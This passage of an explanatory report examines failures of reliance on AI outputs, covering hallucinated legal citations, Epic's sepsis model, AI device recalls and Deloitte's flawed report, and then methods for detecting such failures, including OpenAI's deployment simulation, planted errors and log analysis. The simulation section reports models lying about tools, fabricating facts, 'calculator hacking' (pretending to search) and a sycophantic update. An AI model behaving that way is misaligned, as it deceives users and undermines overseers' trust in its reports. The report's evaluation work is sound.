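| Sepsis cases left out of the calculation | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

A threshold of 37 would catch 60% of the counted cases at Emory, but Michigan would need a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. A hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could therefore miss many patients without any fault in the software.

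The last row also matters because the researchers, on Epic's advice, ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, as these scores are unreliable. This excluded patients who already met the definition of sepsis by then. If they are counted as missed, alerts set to catch 60% of cases catch only 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. These patients may have been visibly ill on arrival, so doctors would have needed an alert less, but a hospital that expects the model to screen everyone should know about the gap.

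Alerts can also make the model look better than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken cultures and given antibiotics, and an alert may prompt staff to do both. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large distortion unlikely. They did not test whether the alerts reduced deaths. All four health systems had adjusted the model beforehand, so the results may not hold for hospitals that don't.

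Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in real time by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version four years after the Michigan study reported its failure, though some of them may have tested it on their own patients and found it adequate.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Recalls give a wider view of medical AI but much less detail about each failure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices through a route called 510(k), which requires a new product to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not require a prospective test on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* describes how gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of products, each cleared because it resembles the last.

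In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 cleared AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, or 6.3% of those studied. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. The others involved problems such as lost functions and physical hazards, which could also occur in a device without AI.

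Of the 182 recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. That figure is a share of recalls, not of devices, and one device can have many recalls. An estimated 96.6% of devices went a full year without any.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall after adjustment for factors such as the manufacturer's type and the medical specialty. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch early. Large companies may also sell more units and have better systems for detecting faults, which would lead to more recalls even if their products were no worse.

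A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the FDA was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers. A second team (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has since counted differently in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper covers 903 devices authorised by August 2024 and takes its recall data from an earlier dataset, which listed 43 devices as recalled. Half of these recalls came within 458 days of authorisation.

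| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw difference is threefold, but after accounting for other features of the devices, Ren and colleagues estimate that the risk of recall at any given time is only 1.39 times as high for devices with missing information as for devices with a study. The 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so it includes no difference. The difference between device types was much clearer, with manufacturers recalling 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of standalone software. Missing validation is a plausible warning sign, but the two studies don't establish that it causes recalls.

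Ren and colleagues also searched incident reports and safety notices. Thirty-one devices had reports of use that differed from what the manufacturer expected, and 12 of these were recalled. They conclude that such problems most often triggered recalls. But their data show only that a device had both a report and a recall, so the unexpected use may not have caused the recall.

No report or notice turned up for 826 of the 903 devices, yet 22 of those 826 were recalled. Anyone who judged safety by the lack of reports would have considered about half of the recalled devices trouble-free.

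### From *Mata v. Avianca* to 2,334 cases

Lawyers began citing invented cases within months of ChatGPT's release. *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, involved two New York lawyers whose research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. One used ChatGPT, and on 1 March 2023 they filed a document citing at least six decisions that did not exist.

On 15 March, 14 days after the plaintiff's lawyers filed their brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, the airline's lawyers questioned the cases it cited. According to the law firm Steptoe, Judge Castel could not find several of them either and ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to produce copies. They did so on 25 April, but ChatGPT had written the copies too, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. The sanctions order records that the truth began to emerge only on 25 May, 85 days after the filing. The judge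 fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had come clean earlier.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025. His database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. It contained 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 by 23 November.

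Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in October 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The problem may now be shrinking. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a decline that Charlotin attributes largely to better AI models and tools. But the latest figures may still grow. The database gained 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but by 23 November it listed only 117 for the fourth quarter. If the quarters refer to decision dates, at least 33 of the additions came from earlier quarters. Another 59 late additions to the third quarter would erase its drop from the second.

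Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, wrote in February that the problem "shows no sign of abating". The database can't show whether the problem is large or small, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI or how many false citations courts miss.

### Why false citations come to light

An outsider can check a legal citation because it is a precise claim. Free Law Project, a US non-profit, offers a free tool that matches citations against more than 18 million in its collection. The opposing side receives the document, knows the subject and benefits from exposing a mistake. The judge then needs the same cases to decide the dispute. Few other AI outputs are read by two experts who have access to the right answer and reasons to look for it.

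Even so, these readers sometimes miss errors, as opposing counsel did in *Noland*. The ABA Journal reports that a Minnesota court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's citations, and objected to being the last line of defence. Courts also introduce errors. A federal judge in Mississippi issued an order, drafted by a law clerk using AI, that contained a nonexistent appeal decision, invented legislative text and statements attributed to people who did not exist. In October 2026 an appeals court gave the case to another judge, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

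Other legal errors are harder to find. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes how to catch each kind. Looking up a citation is enough only to catch invented cases. Checking whether a later court has overturned a real case usually requires a paid service. A needless concession may be apparent only to a lawyer who knows the client, and the opponent has reason not to point it out because they benefit from it.

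Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments. According to Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, the Fifth Circuit has observed that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law. A fall in the number of invented cases could therefore reflect fewer errors, a shift towards errors that opponents miss, or both.

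The output of specialised tools still needs checking. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that legal research products that search real documents before answering gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. Those rates describe older products and may have fallen. But in *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the court warned that errors remain possible even with tools from trusted legal suppliers.

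### Deloitte and a law firm

Consultants seldom have an opponent who checks their reports. In 2025 the Australian government's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The report, which the department published in July, did not disclose that Deloitte had used generative AI, so readers had no particular reason to check the references.

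Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He found up to 20 errors, including references to nonexistent research and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, and alerted the press. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed the use of an Azure OpenAI system, and the Associated Press reported that Deloitte had agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

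The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. If that is right, the false references may have done little damage beyond the work of correcting them and the loss of confidence in the report. This is hard to confirm because Rudge could check whether a book existed far more easily than whether the analysis was sound. The discovery also depended on the department publishing the report. A private client might have filed it without showing it to anyone who knew the literature.

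Law firms face more scrutiny, but lawyers who correct a filing may still not disclose that AI caused the errors. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026, a US appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It also required their firm to certify its filings for two years. Vaquill AI quotes the court as writing that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if the lawyers had admitted using AI when they asked to correct their filing.

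A Colorado lawyer found false citations in his own work before a hearing, did not tell the court and then blamed an intern. In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. An organisation that learns of an error only through such a correction may blame a careless junior employee and keep using the AI tool.

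### AI Consult in Kenya

Studying a tool in real use can also show that it helps. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinicians see patients with a wide range of complaints. With OpenAI, it tested AI Consult, a language model that reads the clinician's notes during a visit and flags possible mistakes. Green means no concern, yellow marks advice the clinician can ignore, and red means the clinician should read the comment before continuing. The clinician still makes the decision.

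*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares clinicians with and without the AI tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors rated a sample of the visits for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers estimate that using it throughout Penda would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000.

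These estimates also imply that many visits would still have a diagnostic error with the tool in place. If 22,000 is 16% of the visits that would have an error each year without the tool, that total is about 137,500, which leaves about 115,500.

The benefit depended partly on getting clinicians to act on the tool's warnings. At first, roughly 35–40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved. Penda had respected colleagues explain why the tool was useful, tracked how each clinician responded to it, and recognised those who used it well. The share then fell to about 20%, while it stayed near 40% among clinicians for whom the software ran silently in the background.

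Penda had set out to reduce underreliance. The independent ratings of errors are the evidence that following the tool more often led to better decisions overall, since clinicians could also have ignored fewer warnings by learning to obey wrong ones. Clinicians also came to trigger fewer red warnings, which suggests that they were learning from the tool, whereas the Polish colonoscopy doctors may have lost skill. Nobody took the tool away to see whether Penda's clinicians had kept what they learned.

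Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they later reported feeling better. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a small benefit would be hard to detect this way. The doctors who rated the visits worked from clinical notes, so a tool that prompts fuller notes could make care look better than it was. OpenAI also supplied the model and helped run the study. Still, unlike the volunteers in Bean and colleagues' experiment, these clinicians were treating real patients, and the study measured what they did with the advice.

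### Who held the right answer

The cases differ most in who was able to compare the outputs with the truth.

| Case | Who relied on the output | Who found the errors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model | Hospital staff | Researchers with patient records | About 3 years from release to publication |
| Recalled AI devices | Doctors and patients | Manufacturers, sometimes after users' reports | Median of 458 days from authorisation to recall |
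| *Mata v. Avianca* | Two lawyers | Opposing counsel, then the judge | 14 days |
| Deloitte's report | A government department | An academic who knew the field | Up to 3 months from publication to correction |
| AI Consult | Clinicians | Independent doctors | During the study |

In each case where it is known in detail who found the failure, it was someone other than the person relying on the AI's output. Whoever found it also had a source to check against that did not depend on the AI, such as patient records or published law. The lawyers in *Mata* instead relied on ChatGPT for copies of the cases it had invented.

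Michigan, however, held its patients' records all along, and the sepsis model's errors still stayed hidden until researchers counted them. How quickly errors come to light seems to depend on how much work it takes to check the AI's output against the facts, and whether someone gains from doing so. An airline's lawyers can look up six cases in an afternoon to help win a dispute, whereas a hospital needs thousands of patients and a team of analysts to measure a sepsis model's accuracy.

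These examples can't prove the general rule, because failures that no independent person could check are unlikely to become examples. But the rule makes sense, because the person who accepted a wrong output usually believes it is right and has no reason to check it further.

Much professional and private use of AI has no independent checker. A company may act on an internal market analysis that no outsider reads, and often no outsider reviews contracts that never lead to a dispute or personal advice from a chatbot. An employer that uses AI to screen job applications sees how the people it hires perform but never learns how those it rejected would have done, so mistaken rejections leave no record.

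A lack of public cases from these fields provides almost no evidence of how often people there accept wrong outputs. If confidential business reports contained 1,000 serious errors, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming public, there would be a 37% chance that none became public. There would also be no public cases if the reports contained no serious errors.

The court cases also do not justify assuming that other professions have the same problem on the same scale. Lawyers' work depends heavily on exact references, which language models have been prone to invent, while an accountant's figures may have to balance before anyone can use them. Consultants might check their work more carefully or less carefully than the lawyers in Charlotin's database. To estimate the share of wrong AI outputs that consultants accept, someone independent would have to check a sample of their work, including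 reports that nobody has complained about.

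## Methods for finding reliance failures earlier

An independent check of finished work, like the one that exposed errors in Deloitte's report, usually comes after someone has already relied on the work. Developers and deployers can look for failures earlier in several ways. Most of these methods estimate the error rate, e, and only a few show what people do with the errors.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

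Deployment simulation tests a new model on conversations people have had with an older one. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI carry it out in five steps.

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the company's list.
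4. AI graders count how often each listed kind occurs, and that rate becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders assess real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

They tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models in the GPT-5 series and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table shows four of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

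| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. The forecast for lying about tools, which includes inventing a tool's results, was very accurate, but the forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation software and the real service. Engineers can reduce these differences.

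On the forbidden content that both methods cover, the simulation predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common more accurately than OpenAI's set of difficult prompts. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). However, a developer can't know before release which rates will change that much. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

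An even simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat this forecast on average across the 20 behaviours (p = 0.66). Many of the rates had barely changed, which makes the old rate hard to improve on. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer to the actual rate for eight.

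Williams and colleagues also made some of their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release. They registered a first set in March 2026, improved their software after the model came out, and registered new forecasts in April before looking at the outcomes.

The audit for unlisted problems may be more useful than the forecasts. It found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, when it was applied afterwards to a simulation of that model. This is only one fairly common behaviour, and OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

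For failures of reliance, the simulation's main limitation is that it stops at the model's reply, so it doesn't show whether people act on it. If 322 replies in 100,000 contain fabricated facts, people might act on 10 of them or 300. The graders also count a fact as fabricated only if the model's chain of thought indicates that it isn't true, so they would not count a wrong drug dose given by mistake. And the sample excludes business accounts, API customers and conversations with attached files, so it misses much of the professional work in which people rely on AI.

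Outsiders can run a rougher version with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations, and in 63.9% of comparisons the results correctly predicted which of two models would do better. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data.

### Simulating the user as well

A developer could extend the simulation by having another model play the user and react to each reply. But simulated users may not accept wrong answers as often as people do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared users' real next messages with ones written by a GPT-based simulator, using WildChat conversations in which ChatGPT had challenged or endorsed something the user believed.

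| ChatGPT's position | Real users who pushed back | Simulated users who pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly challenged the user | 24% | 49% |
| Wrongly endorsed the user's belief | 12% | 58% |

In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and ChatGPT agreed with part of the argument. The real user then repeated the claim, but the simulated user, which was supposed to hold the same belief, explained why the claim was wrong. A developer who used this simulator to test for sycophancy would find that simulated users caught many of the errors, when real users would probably have left most of them unchallenged.

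Pushback in these figures is only a rough guide to whether users accepted an answer. The figures come from an exploratory part of the study, and an AI model judged both who was right and who pushed back. They also exclude users who stopped replying, some of whom may have silently rejected the answer.

Other research has found the opposite bias. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer service tasks and found that the simulators pushed back less often when something went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Simulated users were also a worse substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English than for others. Because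 the bias changes with the model, the task and the person imitated, a developer can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

### Tests with real people before release

In *Beyond Static AI Evaluations*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) use the term "human interaction evaluation" for a test of how people use a model or what results from that use. The UK experiment with medical scenarios was one such test. The evaluator chooses the harm to study, then the users and tasks, then what to measure. They must also decide whether to measure the total risk, the risk the model adds compared with not using it, or the risk left after a safeguard.

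As an example, they outline a test of overreliance in hiring. Some managers would choose between candidates on their own, and others would have help from one of five Llama models that could summarise applications, look up information and predict how well each candidate would do. The measures would include how much the managers regretted their decisions, how accurate they thought the model was, and how long they waited between queries. These measures would give some information about how people use the advice, but to calculate a, the evaluator would also need to know which pieces of advice were wrong and whether the managers followed them.

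Testing whether people accept more wrong outputs from a new version of an AI can require many participants. Suppose the share of wrong outputs that people accept rises from 30% to 40%. A test with an 80% chance of detecting this rise would need about 350 wrong outputs from each version. If 4% of outputs are wrong, people would have to review nearly 9,000 outputs per version to see that many.

Evaluators can save money by selecting questions that the model gets wrong, as several of the experiments with explanations did. But this may change the result, because people may notice that the tool is often wrong and become more careful. The selected errors may also be easier or harder to spot than those in ordinary use.

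Ibrahim and colleagues discuss other obstacles. Companies update their models without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat a study. People recruited online are disproportionately Western and educated. Exposing participants to harmful advice raises ethical problems, and for the worst cases the researchers suggest using records of past conversations instead. Most of the 21 earlier studies they reviewed tested a single model or a single type of task.

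This kind of test can also miss harms that take months to appear, but it is the only method here that can measure acceptance before any customer relies on the system.

### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged rollout, a company gives a new model to a small group, watches for problems and then expands access. If the company assigns access at random, it can compare people who have the new model with those who still have the old one over the same period.

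Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, and a new version gives seriously harmful advice in one of every 100,000. Releasing it to everyone would cause about 700 failures in the first week, while releasing it to 1% of users would cause about seven. If users report one failure in 20, there is about a 70% chance that the company receives no reports of those seven. The small release limits the harm during that week even if nobody notices the fault, but it prevents later failures only if the company looks for the fault before expanding access.

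*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI let some of its own staff use a model built for long tasks and saw failures that its existing evaluations had not covered. The company paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, and gave users more control.

OpenAI lost time by doing this, and probably some useful work. Employees may also be better than customers at recognising a failure. They may use a different version of the product too, which is partly why Anthropic's staff missed a Claude Code bug in 2026. What the developer measures matters as much as the size of the first group. OpenAI's small trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update recorded whether people liked the answers, so its results favoured the faulty version.

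To track reliance during a rollout, a company would need to review a random sample of the early conversations and ask some of the users what they did with the answers. Few users would have acted on a wrong answer within days, so the company would have to wait longer before expanding access.

### Planting errors

Airports can directly measure how often security officers miss threats. Their X-ray software occasionally projects a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Because the location of each false threat is known, the software can record the share that each officer detects. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* describes this as the typical way for airports to measure detection.

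Anthropic used the same method when it showed a dangerous command to each of Claude Code's testers, and a deployer could use it on its own AI outputs. If a law firm planted 100 errors in AI-drafted contracts and its lawyers corrected 70, the acceptance rate of wrong outputs would be about 30%. If the lawyers also corrected 84 real errors, and they catch real errors as often as planted ones, the firm could estimate that the drafts contained 84 / 0.7 = 120 real errors and that 36 got through.

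The result depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger report in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected threats look artificial. If lawyers can recognise a planted clause by its slightly different style, they will catch planted errors more often than real ones, and the firm will underestimate a. If the firm plants only invented cases, it won't learn how often its lawyers miss a real case that doesn't support the argument.

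Small samples also make these estimates imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the law firm's 30% runs from about 21% to 40%. For one lawyer who accepted 3 of 10 planted errors, it runs from about 7% to 65%, which is too wide to tell whether that lawyer is careless. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining data to get a large enough sample and using a large, representative collection of threats.

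Planting errors also changes how people work. In visual search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed a smaller share of targets when targets were more common. A firm that plants enough errors to raise their frequency from 1% to 10% may therefore make its staff more alert. This is a benefit while the programme runs, but the measured rate at which staff accept errors will be lower than the rate at a firm that plants none.

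Planting errors raises an ethical problem because someone may act on them. Anthropic avoided this by changing only the text on the screen, so that approving a dangerous command did nothing. A hospital would need software that withdraws a wrong dose before it reaches the patient. If the hospital planted 100 wrong doses a week, staff accepted 30 of them, and the software failed to withdraw 1% of those, about 16 a year would still reach patients. Using copies of old cases or simulated patients would therefore be safer.

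Staff can agree in advance to have errors planted in a tool's outputs without knowing which outputs are false. They may object less if the employer uses the results to improve the tool and the workflow rather than to punish individuals. A member of the public who asks a chatbot about chest pain hasn't agreed to this, and the company can't retract a false answer once the person has closed the app. Planting errors in a consumer chatbot would therefore be very hard to justify for anything important.

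### Estimating how many errors nobody found

Capture–recapture estimates the number of unseen errors without planting any. Ecologists developed it to count animals such as fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

For AI outputs, two people check the same documents without seeing each other's notes. Suppose the first finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 12 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 40 errors, or 30%. If she found 30% of all errors, and her total was 30, there must be 100:

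estimated errors = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together they found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different errors, so about 42 remain unseen. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on an overlap of only 12 errors. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 65 to 130 errors in total.

The same numbers can also give an acceptance rate. Suppose the first reviewer is the employee who normally uses the tool, and the second is an auditor who checks the original outputs. The employee caught 12 of the 30 errors the auditor found, or 40%, so the employee accepted an estimated 60% of wrong outputs.

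These calculations assume that each reviewer is as likely to find an error the other missed as one the other found. In practice, some errors are obvious to everyone and others fool almost everyone. In the following example, each reviewer finds 70% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones.

| Errors | Number | First reviewer finds | Second reviewer finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 35 | 35 | 24.5 |
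| Hard | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 40 | 25 |

The estimate is 40 × 40 / 25 = 64 errors. The reviewers have found 55, so they would conclude that about nine remain, when 45 actually do. Their lists overlap heavily because they both found the easy errors, which makes the search look nearly complete. An error that neither could recognise, such as a false claim in a field neither knows, doesn't affect the calculation.

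The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer checks only citations and the other mostly checks figures, they will find few of the same errors, however thorough they are. Deployers should therefore give both reviewers the same task but choose people with different training and sources. Two chatbots would be cheap reviewers, but they may well miss the same errors, as the AI checkers in *Noland* did.

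The main drawback of this method is that it requires a second full review. A deployer can limit the work by reviewing a random sample of outputs, which should include some that nobody has complained about. Unlike planting errors, this method puts nobody at additional risk.

### Analysing logs without reading conversations

Developers store far more user conversations than people could review, and they have promised many users privacy. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024), uses AI models to read the conversations instead of staff. One model summarises each conversation without personal details. The software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few users, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information before an analyst sees them.

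In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Finding wrong answers is harder than identifying topics, because the model that reads the logs would need the correct answers for comparison.

Later Anthropic studies applied a similar approach to questions more closely related to reliance, such as the risk of false beliefs and how often users interrupt agents. *Urania* (2025), by researchers at Google, adds differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's conversations can affect the published results.

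Stronger privacy protections make rare failures harder to find. If an analyst can see only groups of at least 1,000 users, a fault that produces dangerous answers for 200 people will be merged into a larger group or discarded. A developer can lower the threshold for serious harms, but descriptions of smaller groups may reveal more about individuals.

Logs also end when the user leaves, so they can show that someone was told a wrong dose and wrote "thanks", but seldom whether the person took the medicine. Coding tools are an exception because the software can record whether the generated code stays in the project, as Baumann and colleagues did. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in *Position* that governments should connect information about how people use AI with data on applications and incidents. For example, a health service could link the advice a tool gave with what the doctor prescribed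 and what happened to the patient. It could then measure a, but it would have to combine very sensitive records.

### Slowing users down

Interface friction is any feature that makes a user pause before acting on an output, such as a confirmation box or a delay. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three kinds of friction with 199 online participants, who chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These participants overrelied on the AI less than people who saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that follows user ratings might remove those designs.

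Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's also lets the deployer calculate the switch fraction and look for cases where people dropped a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

A clinical trial by Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested much stronger friction. It used a conventional alert, without AI, that warned clinicians against combining the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that can dangerously increase its effect. Clinicians whose alert made it very hard to continue dropped the order 57.2% of the time, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

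Frequent friction can lose its effect, which may be why Claude Code's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and a careful check takes 10 seconds, checking every action would take nearly three hours. If 0.8% of the actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimates for its API, checking only those would take 80 seconds. The software would have to identify those eight correctly, and errors in the other 992 would need another safeguard.

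### Who must monitor by law

The EU's AI Act applies most of its monitoring duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. The Act calls the company that places a system on the market the "provider", which may be a firm that built a hiring tool on someone else's model.

| Article | Who is responsible | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Give deployers instructions that cover accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks |
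| 14 | Provider, with measures for the deployer to carry out | Design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system and report risks |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days |

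The provider must report sooner in some cases, for example within 10 days if the system may have caused a death. Deployers that control the system's automatic logs must also keep them for at least six months.

These duties were due to take full effect in 2026 and 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists itself, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

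Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to addressing whether users accept wrong outputs. It mentions automation bias by name and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it and to disregard the system's output, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how often they accept wrong outputs. Article 72 concerns the system's performance, so a provider's monitoring plan could include data on acceptance or cover only accuracy. Article 73 covers incidents that a system causes "directly or indirectly", which could include a missed tumour if a doctor relied on the AI's result, but it applies only after serious harm has occurred and someone has connected it with the system.

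A deployer could therefore train its staff, keep its logs and report every known incident without learning its acceptance rate. Even in the EU, these articles would also not cover many of the failures in law and consulting. The Act's high-risk list includes tools that help judges research the law, but not chatbots that lawyers use to draft briefs or consultants use to write reports.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions connected with their medical devices. Its rules include events caused by user error, so they can cover cases where a doctor wrongly relied on an AI device. As under Article 73, someone first has to recognise that the device was connected to the event.

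The FDA has shown interest in more active monitoring. In September 2025, it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how users interact with them. The request created no new duties. Draft guidance from January 2025 had recommended that some manufacturers plan to monitor performance after release, but FDA guidance is not binding.

A 2016 law exempts some medical software from the FDA's device rules. This can include software that advises doctors, provided they can review the basis for each recommendation and so don't need to rely primarily on it. The supplier doesn't have to show that doctors actually review it, and most people in the experiment with the chatbot Theta never opened a link.
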